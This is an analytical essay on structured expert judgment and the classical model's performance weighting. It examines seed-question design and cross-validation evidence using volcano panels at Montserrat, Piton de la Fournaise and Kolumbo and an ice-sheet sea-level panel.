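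Dropping a seed can also change scores substantially. Suppose the true values for sixteen seeds fell 3, 5, 5, 3 across an expert's four intervals, which gives a statistical accuracy of 0.036. If the analysts remove one question whose true value lay below the expert's range, the counts become 2, 5, 5, 3 and the score rises to about 0.10. Tadini and colleagues report that the exclusion significantly improved the group's overall performance, as one would expect from removing its worst question.

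### Eight experts out of twenty-eight

With the remaining fifteen seeds, the usual optimization set the accuracy cut-off at 0.43, which gave weight to only two of the 28 experts. The analysts instead chose a cut-off of 0.01, which kept eight experts and still gave the best two substantial weights. The other twenty scored below 0.01, although they had just had a day of lectures on the subject. Tadini and colleagues justify the lower cut-off as good practice when data are scarce and opinions diverge, because it spreads the judgment over more people without losing much accuracy. Like the softened weights on Montserrat, it is a compromise between weighting experts by their scores and using weights a panel can accept.

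For most of the twelve targets, performance weighting and equal weighting produced distributions that peaked in about the same place, but more sharply under performance weighting. The answers differed most on the probability that an eruption would begin within six hours of the first bulletin. The scientists' answers clustered around 90%, while those of a group of four, mostly civil protection officers, clustered around 20%. The smaller group strongly influenced the performance-weighted result because it included some of the high scorers. In the script, the eruption was under way when the second bulletin came out seven hours after the first, but the analysts wrote the script, so this outcome doesn't show who was right.

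Tadini and colleagues give the weighted median for this question as 41% in their table and 62% in their discussion. Several other figures also differ slightly, perhaps because the table and discussion use different weights. When opinion is split between 20% and 90%, few answers lie near the median, so a small change in weights can move it a long way. They also found that without the two best experts, the distributions would have peaked in different places. Those two might be unavailable in a real crisis. Three of the 31 people who started the exercise had to leave because of connection problems, a civil protection emergency or a volcanic crisis elsewhere.

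Their remedy is to score experts once or twice a year while the volcano is quiet and to use the stored scores when a crisis begins. This would keep the scores current and give analysts time to write better questions.

Uncertainty was largest on the questions that asked for a percentage chance. Tadini and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to design seeds that test how well experts assign probabilities to one-off events. They included three seeds that required experts to turn quantities into probabilities, and separately asked how certain the experts would need to be before giving a yes-or-no answer in a crisis. About half the participants misread one of those questions. For future panels, they propose that the facilitator ask experts to imagine 100 or 1,000 very similar volcanoes and say how many would erupt. This makes the question clearer, but it doesn't provide a true value for scoring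 the answers because the volcanoes are imaginary.

The real eruption would have been a better test. It had begun inside the caldera on 9 April, four days before the exercise, and it stopped on 24 May. Two of the twelve targets were about how long the imaginary eruption would last. The analysts could have asked the same about the real one and scored the answers six weeks later, a delay that would have been acceptable in an exercise, though not in an emergency.

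### Kolumbo: twenty seeds, mostly from elsewhere

Kolumbo is a submarine volcano next to Santorini in the Aegean Sea. In 1650 it built a cone of pumice up through the sea surface and then exploded. The eruption caused tsunamis, and its gas killed tens of people on Santorini. Kolumbo has not erupted since, so scientists know that eruption only from historical accounts and deposits. *The Kolumbo Volcanic Field, Greece* (Bevilacqua, de’ Michieli Vitturi and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 15 specialists who answered 64 target questions at two workshops, on Santorini in May 2023 and in Pisa that October. Some of the target questions were about the 1650 eruption, and the rest were about the next one.

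*Questionnaires adopted in the Kolumbo elicitation* lists every question. The analysts asked the panel seventeen seed questions in May and three more, on rock chemistry, in October. The table sorts all twenty by the source of the answer.

| Source of the answer | Seeds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kolumbo itself | 2 | Number of earthquakes of magnitude 3.5 or more within 30 km, 1910–2010 |
| Santorini | 2 | Median time that crystals spent in the magma before an eruption about 22,000 years ago |
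| Other submarine volcanoes | 4 | Height reached by the 2022 Hunga Tonga tsunami on an island 75 km away |
| Volcanoes on land | 7 | Highest ash cloud at Tambora in the three years before its 1815 eruption |
| Worldwide records | 3 | Share of volcanic tsunamis attributed directly to submarine eruptions |
| Computer models | 2 | Width of a modelled gas cloud 130 km from the vent |

Every answer was already on record, so none of the seeds are predictions. Only two concern Kolumbo, which makes most of the set adjacent retrodictions, the least favoured type.

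There is a good argument for borrowing seeds in this way, because the experts also relied on other volcanoes to answer the target questions. *Extended commentary of the target answers in the Kolumbo elicitation*, by Bevilacqua and colleagues, describes how the panel judged whether pyroclastic flows had formed in 1650. The group searched a global database of submarine eruptions and found such flows largely confined to water no more than 100 metres deep. Its answers on tsunamis and on how fast a new cone might grow also relied on worldwide data. It makes sense to test experts' knowledge of Hunga Tonga if they use that volcano to estimate what Kolumbo might do.

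Some seeds clearly test reasoning. In one of the model questions, experts are given the width of a gas cloud in a wind of 1 metre per second, which is 60 km at a distance of 50 km and 120 km at 130 km. They are also told that in a wind of 8 metres per second the cloud is 13 km wide at 50 km, and they must estimate its width at 130 km. Simple proportion gives 26 km, and an expert who understands how clouds spread can judge how far to trust that figure and how wide a range to put around it. This is closer to forecasting than recalling a fact is, although the true value comes from a model, not a measurement.

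Other seeds have the right subject but test something of little use for the targets. One of the two Kolumbo questions asked for the ratio between the standard deviations of two chemical measurements on 24 pumice samples. A Santorini question asked how much the range of silica contents in a study shrank when the extreme values at both ends were trimmed. That one at least concerns the tails of a distribution, which experts must judge when they give a 5th and a 95th percentile. Another seed asked what percentage of volcanic deaths in the twentieth century, up to 1980, were due directly to gas. It closely resembles the Montserrat question about pyroclastic flows, and Aspinall worked on both panels.

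The analysts again excluded one seed question, this time because it was ambiguous. It asked for the sulphur dioxide output of the 2022 Hunga Tonga eruption in tonnes, but it gave a figure in millions of tonnes of gas and ash for one earlier eruption and a figure for sulphur dioxide alone for another. This is a sounder reason for exclusion than scattered answers, because an expert could miss the true value by misreading the question.

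### Seeds beside targets

The seeds cover the subjects of the targets unevenly. Six targets were about the chance of a major tsunami, and two seeds dealt with tsunamis. Twenty-one of the 64 targets were about gas, including six on the composition of the gas at the vent. After the analysts excluded the sulphur dioxide question, the remaining seeds on gas were about deaths, the daily output of sulphur dioxide from Stromboli in Italy, and the modelled cloud. No seed was about the composition of volcanic gas.

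The targets also differed from the seeds in format. Of the 64 targets, 34 were probabilities of events, such as an eruption within 30 years. None of the seeds was the probability of a single event, so the panel had the same problem as on Montserrat. The closest seed was about Kick'em Jenny, a submarine volcano in the Caribbean. Instruments had detected 14 episodes of underwater sound from it between 1938 and 2018, and the experts estimated what percentage of these had also produced visible signs of an eruption. The corresponding target was the probability that a major episode of unrest at Kolumbo would not lead to an eruption within six months. The Kick'em Jenny percentage is an observed frequency, but experts who can estimate it well are at least practised in the right sort of reasoning.

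The panel gave incoherent probabilities, even when experts who scored well on quantities got more weight. It judged how likely the next eruption was to produce a ground-hugging current made mostly of volcanic gas, and separately how likely a release of carbon dioxide was in association with that eruption. Bevilacqua and colleagues point out that these are almost the same question, because any such current would be mostly carbon dioxide. With equal weights, the median probability was 52% for the current and 13% for the carbon dioxide release. Performance weighting barely changed the gap, giving 58% and 20%. The ranges covered most of the scale from 0 to 100%, so Bevilacqua and colleagues see no basis for relying on the medians.

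### How far the weights moved the Kolumbo answers

*Mean and percentile values of the target answers in the Kolumbo elicitation* (2025) lists the pooled answers to every target under both methods. The two medians differed by less than five percentage points for half of the 34 probabilities, and by more than ten for five of them. For 25 of the 30 other quantities, such as volumes and durations, the medians were within a factor of two of each other. Performance weighting narrowed the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile for 25 of the 34 probabilities, typically by about 15%. The table gives some examples, with the 5–95% ranges in brackets.

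| Target | Equal weighting | Performance weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Eruption within 30 years | 0.68% (0.005–18%) | 0.75% (0.009–14%) |
| Major unrest without an eruption in the next six months | 53% (10–89%) | 62% (15–91%) |
| Major tsunami, if the main crater erupts explosively | 64% (15–93%) | 57% (19–92%) |
| Pyroclastic flows that ran more than 1 km in 1650 | 30% (6–83%) | 48% (10–79%) |
| Eruption at least ten times larger than in 1650, if the main cone erupts within 30 years | 0.6% (0.00002–27%) | 5.6% (0.0002–27%) |
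| Gas current reaches more than 7 km west, if one forms | 30% (4–63%) | 17% (2–48%) |
| Duration of the next eruption | 48 days (0.7–1,050) | 10 days (0.6–373) |

The main estimate of the probability of an eruption within 30 years hardly depends on how the experts are weighted. *Future eruptions of the Kolumbo volcanic field* (Francalanci and Mastroianni, 2025) uses the weighted median of 0.75% and gives a range of 0.4% to 14%. The lower end in the published percentiles is about 0.009%, some forty times smaller, so one of the two figures is probably a mistake. This discrepancy would matter more than the choice of weights to an official deciding how seriously to take the low end.

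The weights matter more for rarer events. The probability of a much larger eruption than in 1650 rose almost tenfold, and the probability that carbon dioxide would escape during unrest without an eruption rose from 6.5% to 17%. Bevilacqua and colleagues describe the two carbon dioxide figures as in broad agreement. That is reasonable because the ranges run from about 1% to 60% or 70%, but anyone who used only the medians would plan differently depending on which one they used.

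The duration of the next eruption is harder to interpret. In the published percentiles, the median falls from 48 days under equal weighting to 10 under performance weighting. The commentary by Bevilacqua and colleagues reports the reverse, with the equally weighted distribution peaking at about 10 days and the weighted one at about 100. One of the documents probably has the labels swapped. Bevilacqua and colleagues conclude that planners should allow for many weeks or even months. If the published percentiles are right, that advice fits the equally weighted answer better than the weighted one.

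Since nobody knows the true answers, a large shift is not evidence that the weighted answer is better, but a few targets can be checked against chemistry or physics. The panel estimated the make-up of the gas at the vent in 1650, leaving out water vapour. The experts put hydrogen sulphide at under 1%, and the only other major gas, hydrogen chloride, is usually a minor part, so carbon dioxide and sulphur dioxide should add up to nearly 99%. Bevilacqua and colleagues report totals of 96% under equal weighting and about 82% under performance weighting. The means in their published percentiles add up to 95% and 88%, a smaller gap in the same direction. They infer that some experts misunderstood the problem, "especially" the more highly weighted ones.

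Performance weighting therefore gave the worse answer on a question with a built-in check. This was one question out of 64, and a misunderstanding is not the same as poor judgment of uncertainty. But the question was about gas composition, a subject the seeds had not covered and where there was least reason to expect the scores to apply.

The panel's estimates also passed a consistency check. An eruption column rises higher when magma comes out faster, along a curve that volcanologists have fitted to past eruptions. The panel's pooled estimates of the mean height and mean rate for the 1650 eruption lie on that curve, though some individual experts' estimates do not. Bevilacqua and colleagues take this as a reason to be confident that the procedure gives a group answer better than most individual ones. But the equally weighted and performance-weighted answers agreed quite well here, so the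 result is due mainly to pooling, which needs no seed questions. Many of the experts also knew the relation and would have tried to make their estimates fit it.

The panel also missed a chance to write domain prediction seeds. One target question asked for the volume of the next eruption if it came from somewhere in the volcanic field other than the main cone. The panel's discussion of this question prompted a new study, which calculated the volumes of 19 cones around Kolumbo. They ranged from 0.03 to 0.77 cubic kilometres and averaged 0.24. The experts used these results in their answers, but several still gave ranges much narrower than the spread among the cones. If the analysts had asked for the average and largest volumes before the study was finished, they could have scored the experts on Kolumbo's own eruptions.

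## Tests of whether seed scores carry over, 2008 to 2021

The panels on Montserrat, Piton de la Fournaise and Kolumbo gave more weight to experts who had done well on seed questions, on the assumption that they would also do better on the target questions. This weighting is justified only if differences in seed scores come from the experts themselves and not from luck on ten or fifteen questions. The better experts must also keep their lead on other questions, including ones like the targets, and the weights must improve the pooled expert enough to justify giving up equal weighting. Since 2008 researchers have tested most of these conditions by setting weights on some of a panel's seed questions and checking them on the rest. Very few tests have checked whether better performance on seed questions carries over to the targets.

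### The argument from empirical control

Cooke's main reason for scoring experts does not depend on the results of those tests. Cooke and Goossens list four conditions that a method of combining expert judgments must meet to count as scientific. Reviewers must be able to see all the data and reproduce the result. Analysts must subject the experts' numbers to empirical quality control, give experts no reason to misstate their opinions, and not prejudge anyone before the scores are in. Anyone who commits to such a method and then rejects its result must name a necessary condition that it violated. Hanea and Nane know of nobody who has done this, though they acknowledge that part of the field does not accept the classical model and that other writers have proposed different sets of conditions.

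The model uses seed questions to meet the requirement of empirical control. In *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) defend an ice-sheet panel by arguing that scientists may be unable to check their models against measurements, but they can check the experts who judge how uncertain the models are.

This argument supports asking seed questions more than it supports using them to weight experts. Analysts can also use the seeds to score an equally weighted combination of the experts' judgments, and Cooke and Goossens say there is no scientific objection to a client preferring that combination if its accuracy is acceptable. They add that no theorem guarantees performance weighting will do better, and that it is easy to invent cases where it does worse. The case for the weights therefore depends on how they have performed.

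### The Delft database

For each of the 45 panels up to 2006, Cooke and Goossens compared the answers to the seed questions from the performance-weighted combination of experts, the equally weighted combination and the best single expert. They ranked the three by the product of statistical accuracy and information. Performance weighting beat both alternatives in 27 panels and was the same as the best expert in 15 others. Equal weighting came first in one panel and the best single expert in two. Colson and Cooke (2017) report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that performance weighting beat equal weighting in all but one of the next 33 panels, from 2006 to March 2015.

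Hanea and Nane reanalyzed 74 of the panels and treated small differences in accuracy as meaningless. Among the 63 panels with at least ten seeds, performance weighting was clearly more accurate in 32, equal weighting was clearly more accurate in 5, and the two were indistinguishable in 26. Performance weighting had the higher information score in the vast majority of panels.

All these comparisons used the same seeds to set the weights and the cut-off and to score the result, so much of the advantage is built in. Cooke and Goossens concede that forecasting techniques always do better on the data used to fit them. They write that if differences between experts did not persist beyond the seeds, this would "cast a long shadow" over performance weighting.

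The database also tests a stricter version of the method than volcanologists have used. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, says that Aspinall preferred a cut-off low enough for every expert to keep some weight. Cooke thinks this is not really consistent with the theory but grants that it has worked well in practice. To make the panels comparable, he applied the usual optimization to Aspinall's data. One Montserrat entry has 11 experts and eight seed questions. A follow-up has 77 experts and only five seed questions, and optimization gives all the weight to one of those experts.

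### Leaving out one seed at a time

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), Robert Clemen of Duke University asked how the model performs on questions not used to set the weights. As Cooke describes the test, Clemen removed each seed in turn, set the weights on the remaining ones and used them to predict the missing one. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 9 of the 14 panels he examined. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable to performance weighting would occur about 21% of the time, and Clemen found no significant difference between them.

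Cooke checked half of Clemen's figures and confirmed them, but argued that the procedure disadvantages performance weighting because removing a seed raises the scores of the experts who got it wrong. Those experts then have more influence on the pooled answer to that same seed.

*Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) gives an example with a coin. One expert says the probability of heads is 0.8 and another says 0.2, and the analyst weights them by how probable each made the observed tosses. After five heads and five tails, the weights are equal and the pooled probability of heads is 0.5. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one. The pooled probability of heads becomes $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$, so the missing tail gets a probability of only 0.32. A head gets the same probability when it is left out.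 Over all ten tosses, the performance-weighted forecast appears about 87 times worse than the equally weighted one, since $(0.5/0.32)^{10}\approx87$, although the two are the same when all the data are used.

Weights in real panels can also change a lot when one seed is removed. In a panel with 23 seeds on how radioactive material disperses in the air, one expert's weight ranged from 0.41 to 1 depending on which seed Cooke removed. So the bias is real, but Cooke does not measure how much of Clemen's result it explains. In 2008 he offered it only as a possible partial explanation.

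Lin and Cheng ran two other leave-one-out tests. The 2008 test covered 28 panels and found performance weighting significantly better, while the 2009 test covered 40 and found no significant difference. Cooke later compared the 2008 figures with the published ones and found little resemblance. For six of the 28 panels, he could not tell which study Lin and Cheng had used. For the space-debris panel, they gave the performance-weighted pooled expert a combined score of 0.000006, compared with 0.25 in the database. Until someone explains these discrepancies, both results are weak evidence.

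### Splitting the seeds in half

In his reply to Clemen, Cooke used a different test on 13 panels with at least 16 seeds each. He used one half of each panel's seeds to set the weights and the other half to score the pooled expert, then swapped the halves. Performance weighting had the higher product of accuracy and information in 20 of the 26 runs. Cooke gives the probability of 20 or more wins by chance as 0.0012, but that is the probability of 21 or more. The correct figure is 0.0047, which is still small.

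The products hide some of what happened. Cooke lists both component scores for every run, and counting them separately gives the following table.

| Score on the half not used for weights | Performance weighting higher | Equal | Equal weighting higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical accuracy | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| Information | 22 | 0 | 4 |
| Product of the two | 20 | 0 | 6 |

Performance weighting was ahead on accuracy in only half of the runs, but it was more consistently ahead on information, meaning that its ranges were narrower. Narrower ranges are better if they contain as many true values as the wide ones, and in most runs they did about as well or better. But performance weighting could fail badly. In one run from a panel on how rain washes radioactive particles out of the air, the weighted pooled expert had an accuracy of 0.0001, against 0.11 with equal weights. Two of the 20 wins came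 from a panel on how radioactive material moves through soil, in which both pooled experts were very inaccurate, scoring 0.001 or below.

Accuracy is hard to compare with few seeds. In his 2013 review, Cooke simulated a severely overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges hold only 60% of the true values. With five seeds, this expert has a 24% chance of scoring higher on accuracy than a perfectly calibrated one. With ten seeds, the chance is still 14%. If the expert's ranges hold 80% of the true values, even 50 seeds are too few to tell the two apart reliably. Cooke writes that performance-weighted and equally weighted pools of experts usually differ by about as much as the 80% expert and the perfectly calibrated one, and that detecting this difference would take some 90 similar panels with ten seeds each.

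These figures are a further reason to follow Hanea and Nane's advice and read little into differences between respectable scores.

### Every possible split

Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) went further and used every possible split of a panel's seeds into one group for setting the weights and another for testing, with at least one seed in each. A panel with ten seeds has 1,022 such splits. They did this for 62 panels, breaking up the largest sets of seeds to keep the computation manageable. Cooke's review reports a ratio for each panel, the weighted score divided by the equally weighted score, averaged over the splits. The ratio was above 1 in 45 of the 62 panels, and its geometric mean over all the panels was 2.46.

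This is the largest of the tests. When Eggstaff and colleagues based weights on only a few seeds, the experts' scores on those seeds did not predict their scores on the larger set, yet performance weighting still beat equal weighting. Cooke suggests that, if other studies confirm this, panels could use fewer seeds. But part of the gain may come simply from using fewer experts. A pool of two people usually has narrower ranges than a pool of twelve, however the analysts pick the two, and Cooke expects a small subset to be more informative than the whole panel. Choosing experts at random might then bring some of the same benefit, though the client could end up with the worst ones.

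Colson and Cooke tested the 33 panels from after 2006. They set weights on 80% of the seeds, tested them on the remaining 20%, and averaged over all such splits. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 panels, which would have a probability of about 0.001 if the methods were equal. Setting weights on most of the seeds is close to what a real panel does, but it leaves very few to test on. With ten seeds, each test uses two. A pooled expert whose range misses one of those two still gets an accuracy score of 0.19, and one whose ranges hold both gets 0.36 or 0.94, depending on whether the two values fall on the same side of the median. Cooke had recommended in 2013 that the test set contain at least eight seeds. But he had also argued that small test sets have the same bias as leaving out one seed at a time, so performance weighting may have won in those 26 panels despite a bias against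 it.

Flandoli and colleagues (2011) ran a smaller test, drawing 500 random splits for each of five datasets. Cooke reports that their code optimized the cut-off incorrectly and confused the uniform background with the logarithmic one. He recalculated two of their cases with Eggstaff's code, using every split. For a Vesuvius panel with 16 seeds, Flandoli and colleagues had found scores of 0.377 for performance weighting and 0.365 for equal weighting. Cooke's corrected scores were 0.231 and 0.380, so equal weighting did better out of sample on this panel.

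Performance weighting helps when a panel includes good experts, so its benefit varies from panel to panel. In his review, Cooke took four panels that were new at the time, set weights using each single seed and each pair of seeds, and scored the result on all the seeds. Performance weighting won in 116 of 120 cases for a panel on Asian carp in Lake Erie, 48 of 55 for one on childhood obesity, and 43 of 66 for the first ice-sheet panel. It won in only 21 of 55 for a panel on surgery for obstetric fistula. Cooke explains that all eight fistula experts scored poorly, so one of them could do well on one or two seeds by luck, receive most of the weight and then do badly on the rest.

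Together, these tests suggest that performance weighting beats equal weighting on unseen questions of the same kind in roughly three panels out of four, mostly by giving narrower ranges without losing much accuracy. The studies are not fully independent, because they draw on the same collection of panels and Cooke carried out or checked most of the analyses. Thomas Mazzuchi, who worked on the test that used every split, later published with Cooke. However, the data are public, so anyone can repeat the analyses.

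### Whether experts really differ

*Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an appendix to the later paper by Cooke and colleagues, covers 49 panels held after 2006. Only 140 of their 530 experts had an accuracy score above 0.05. In most panels the best and worst experts' scores differed by a factor of at least 10,000, and most panels had one or two experts with acceptable scores.

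Accuracy is so sensitive to a few misses that some of this spread would appear even among equally skilled people. Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke tested the "random expert hypothesis", that the differences are only noise. They shuffled the answers within each panel many times, so that each shuffled "expert" combined answers from different colleagues. If panel members were interchangeable, the real scores would look like the shuffled ones. They reported that the real panels differed far more than shuffling could explain, and rejected the hypothesis.

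This result is better evidence than cross-validation that seed scores are not just luck. Some experts consistently give ranges that are too narrow, and others do not. But the result covers only seed questions, and an expert who does consistently well on those could do consistently poorly on other kinds of questions.

### What no split of the seeds can show

Suppose two volcanologists answer 16 seed questions about lava flows, and the analysts set weights using the first eight. One expert specializes in lava, and the true answers fall into this expert's four intervals 1, 3, 4 and 0 times, for an accuracy score of 0.66. The other studies explosive eruptions and has counts of 3, 2, 2 and 1, for a score of 0.03. If their information scores are similar, the lava specialist gets about 25 times as much weight. On the other eight questions, the lava specialist's counts are 0, 4, 3 and 1, for a score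 of 0.66, and the other expert's are 2, 2, 3 and 1, for a score of 0.19. The lava specialist scores higher on both halves, so the weights pass the test.

Splitting the 16 lava questions to test the weights gives good evidence if the target is the length of the next lava flow. If the target is instead the height of the next explosion's ash column, the weights may favour the wrong expert, and no split can reveal this because the same analysts chose all 16 questions from the same subject. Testing every split gives a more precise result for lava but no information about explosions. The same problem may have occurred with gas composition at Kolumbo.

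It is uncertain how far skill at giving ranges carries over from one subject to another. General-knowledge scores don't predict experts' scores in their own field, which is a reason to doubt seeds from adjacent fields too. But general knowledge is further from most targets than adjacent seeds are, so the finding doesn't show that adjacent seeds are useless. Hanea and Nane write that researchers don't yet know how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring domains, and suggest separate panels with their own seeds when a study covers several disciplines.

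Sorting the existing panels by type of seed could show whether performance weighting does better with domain seeds. But some older studies did not publish their questions, and Hanea and Nane ask analysts to publish them in future and to state the type of each seed. Even with every question published, sorting the panels would show only how well each type of seed predicts other seeds of that type.

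### Targets that later resolved

The direct test is to wait until the answers to the target questions are known, which Cooke says has been possible in only a few studies. In the option traders' panel the seeds and targets were the same, so it could not test whether scores carry over from one to the other. The study of property rents comes closer to a direct test. Three portfolio managers and two risk analysts gave ranges for 16 seeds, the quarterly indices of prime office rents in Amsterdam, Rotterdam, The Hague and Utrecht. The targets were the rents of properties that an investment firm managed. After a year, the analysts collected the actual rents for 15 targets.

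One portfolio manager had an accuracy of 0.33 on the 16 seeds and received all the weight. In Cooke's 2008 table of half-splits, the scores for one "half" of this panel's questions match those for the 16 seeds, so the other half appears to be the 15 rents. On the rents, the portfolio manager had an accuracy of 0.35 and an information score of 0.67, compared with 0.18 and 0.17 for the equally weighted pool. The product of accuracy and information was therefore about eight times higher with the weights from the seeds.

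This is what the method's supporters would predict, and it involves real targets. But it comes from one panel of five people, whose seeds were indices of nearly the same thing as the targets, a year ahead. A rent index is much more closely related to a rent than the deaths caused by pyroclastic flows are to next year's eruption. The choice was also fragile, since Cooke and Goossens found that for eight of the 16 seeds, removing that one seed shifted the pooled expert's answers by about as much as the experts differed among themselves.

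More tests of this kind should be possible. The panels since 2006 include some on future antibiotic resistance in France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, and one on British food prices after Brexit. The true values of some of their targets will be known by now, at least where the conditions that the experts had to assume came about. Hanea and Nane would like future studies to also test whether the choice of weights changes clients' decisions.

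### Objections about what the scores reward

Some objections would remain even if scores carried over perfectly. Clemen also asked whether the weighting, which rewards honesty only over many questions, gives experts a reason to report honestly on each one. Scoring each answer separately and adding up the results, as the Brier score does, would give them one. Cooke rejects this because it can reward the wrong expert.

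His example has two forecasters who each give the chance of rain on 1,000 days, saying 5% on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the first forecaster, it rains on exactly the stated share of days in every group. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The first is perfectly accurate in the statistical sense and the second is far from it, but the second gets a higher quadratic score, 0.835 against 0.665. The quadratic score works like the Brier score, except that higher is better.

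Cooke takes this as a decisive fault in such scores. Someone deciding when to carry an umbrella might disagree, because the second forecaster separated the wet days from the dry ones without a mistake. The stated percentages were wrong but easy to correct. The classical model rewards people whose stated probabilities match frequencies, but a client may also need people who can tell dangerous situations from safe ones. On Montserrat, the seed questions tested only the first ability. The Brier scores that Aspinall and Wadge used to check the panel's forecasts depend on both, so the seed scores were an incomplete test of the skill the forecasts required.

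The classical model also does not directly score how close an expert's best estimate is to the truth. Evidence is mixed on whether its performance weights make the combined best estimates more accurate. Cooke recalls a 1990s study that found no significant difference between performance and equal weighting in how close the medians came to the true values. Eggstaff and colleagues later found that performance weighting had a clear advantage on this measure as well. Hanea and Nane accept that equal weighting often does well for central estimates, but defend unequal weights for quantifying uncertainty. A panel whose clients will use only the median therefore has less to gain from seed questions than one whose clients will use the whole range.

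## The first ice-sheet panel and the dispute over it, 2010 to 2016

The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica hold enough water to raise the sea by some 65 metres. *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise* (Bamber and Aspinall, 2013) dates the first continent-wide observations of how much ice they gain and lose to 1992. This record was 18 years long when the first expert panel on the subject answered its questions in 2010, and about 25 years long by the time of the later panels in 2018, but the panels were forecasting for 2100 and 2200.

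The short record is a bigger problem because ice behaves irregularly. Neighbouring glaciers can respond quite differently to the same warming. Jakobshavn, a large glacier in west Greenland, doubled its speed in the late 1990s. Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on rock below sea level, and floating ice shelves at its edge hold back the ice inland. If warmer seawater thins the shelves, the ice behind them can flow faster, and past some threshold the retreat may become irreversible. Nobody has ever measured such a collapse. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) acknowledged in its 2007 report that models could not yet predict how the ice sheets would change.

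### The panel and its repeat

Jonathan Bamber of the University of Bristol sent a questionnaire to 26 leading experts in 2010, and 14 of them answered. Two years later he asked them the same eleven main questions again, and 13 replied. Aspinall, who had run the Montserrat panels, analyzed the answers. The experts gave a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for the rate at which each of the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets would be raising sea level in 2100, both for the climate they expected and for fixed warming of 2°C and 4°C.

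The performance-weighted answers from 2012 gave a median of 5.4 mm a year from all three ice sheets together for the expected climate, with a 5% chance of 17.6 mm or more. To convert these rates into a total, Bamber and Aspinall assumed that the rate would increase in a straight line from 0.9 mm a year, the experts' estimate for the previous decade. This gave a median sea-level rise of 29 cm by 2100, with a 90% range from 10 to 84 cm.

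The outcomes of the two rounds had a correlation of 0.988, which Bamber and Aspinall take as evidence that the method is robust. The correlation shows that the group was consistent, but the group could still have been wrong. However, the upper limit for West Antarctica, which represents the most dangerous possibility, rose from 10.5 to 16.9 mm a year between the surveys, while the central estimate hardly changed. In a conference abstract, Bamber and Aspinall report that the perceived chance of West Antarctica partly disintegrating this century had also increased.

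### Four seeds, one of them about Iceland

Bamber and Aspinall scored the experts on four seed questions from the survey and write that more would have been desirable. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise from structured expert judgement*, by Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, reproduces one of them as an illustration. It asked for the average "climatic balance" of Iceland's nine main ice caps in 2009/2010, in kilograms per square metre, with a plus sign for a gain and a minus sign for a loss.

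The climatic balance is roughly the snow that a glacier gains in a year minus the snow and ice that melt and run off. A loss of 1,000 kg per square metre is equivalent to a layer of water one metre deep. Few experts would know the figure from memory, so they would have to estimate it from how much snow falls on Iceland, how warm its summers are and how much one year differs from the next. But the climatic balance does not include ice lost by flowing into the sea, which is the process that makes West Antarctica dangerous. The question is therefore an adjacent seed for most of the targets, and arguably a domain seed for melting on Greenland.

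With four seeds, the accuracy score barely separates a careful expert from an overconfident one. If none of the true values fall outside the careful expert's ranges and two lie on each side of the median, the careful expert's statistical accuracy is 0.84. If half of the true values fall outside the overconfident expert's ranges, giving counts of 1, 1, 1, 1, that expert still scores 0.25. The same proportions on sixteen seeds scored 0.001. The information score, normally a minor factor, therefore matters more with four seeds. If it is 1.15 for the careful expert and 3.20 for the overconfident one, the careful expert gets only about 1.2 times the overconfident expert's weight, compared with some 370 times on sixteen seeds.

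Some published analyses of this panel may have used more than four seeds. Colson and Cooke report 7 to 17 seeds per panel for the 33 panels in their collection, which includes this one. Cooke's test of the panel, which set weights on single seeds and pairs of seeds, had 66 cases, the number that eleven seeds would produce (11 single seeds and 55 pairs). The collection may include a later round of answers with more seeds.

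### What the weights changed

In the 2013 paper, performance weights had their most visible effect on the question of whether the faster loss of ice over roughly the previous decade was part of a long-term trend or only natural variability. With equal weights, the experts' probability of a long-term trend averaged about 60% in both surveys. With performance weights, it was 34% in 2010 and 50% in 2012. Bamber and Aspinall reasonably conclude that the experts were exceedingly uncertain, but the weights also moved the 2010 answer from above even odds to below and made the result less stable over time. In 2018, a different group of 22 experts attributed recent changes in Greenland mostly to external causes and was evenly split on West Antarctica. The later group could also be wrong, but its judgments give no reason to think the weighted answer of 2010 was better.

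The effect was much larger in a follow-up trial, in which nine experts used the same protocol to estimate how much each ice sheet would add to sea level by 2100 if the world warmed by 3°C. They gave separate figures for snowfall, meltwater runoff and ice outflow, and the analysts subtracted snowfall from the sum of the other two. Optimized performance weighting kept two of the nine experts.

The trial also tested whether it mattered that these quantities might be extreme together. If runoff in Greenland is far higher than expected, outflow may be too, because the same warming drives both. The analysts asked, for example, how likely runoff was to exceed an expert's 95th percentile for runoff if outflow had exceeded that expert's 95th percentile for outflow. The table gives the resulting sea-level rise in millimetres.

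| How the analysts combined the answers | Mean | 5% | Median | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting, quantities independent | 615 | 238 | 581 | 1,120 |
| Performance weighting, quantities independent | 335 | 71 | 307 | 719 |
| Performance weighting, dependence around the medians | 337 | 64 | 305 | 749 |
| Performance weighting, dependence in the extremes too | 338 | 71 | 292 | 785 |

Accounting for dependence raised the 95th percentile by at most 66 mm, while performance weighting lowered it by 401 mm and nearly halved the mean. At Kolumbo the weights had mostly narrowed the ranges and left the medians roughly unchanged, but here they shifted the whole distribution down. A planner using the weighted median would prepare for 31 cm of sea-level rise from the ice sheets, instead of 58 cm with equal weights.

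Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues attribute the reduction to relying on the "statistically accurate" experts. This describes the arithmetic correctly, but the trial did not test whether those two experts also understood the ice sheets better than the other seven. The results went into a September 2017 briefing note for the members of the 2018 panels, who could therefore see how far the weights had lowered the earlier estimate before giving their own.

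### The objection that disagreement had disappeared

In 2015 Hylke de Vries of the Royal Netherlands Meteorological Institute and Roderik van de Wal of Utrecht University published a reanalysis of the 2013 panel. *Response to commentary by J. L. Bamber, W. P. Aspinall* (2016) restates their two main objections, that the experts had never been asked the question the panel's paper answered, and that the experts disagreed far more than a single pooled distribution suggested.

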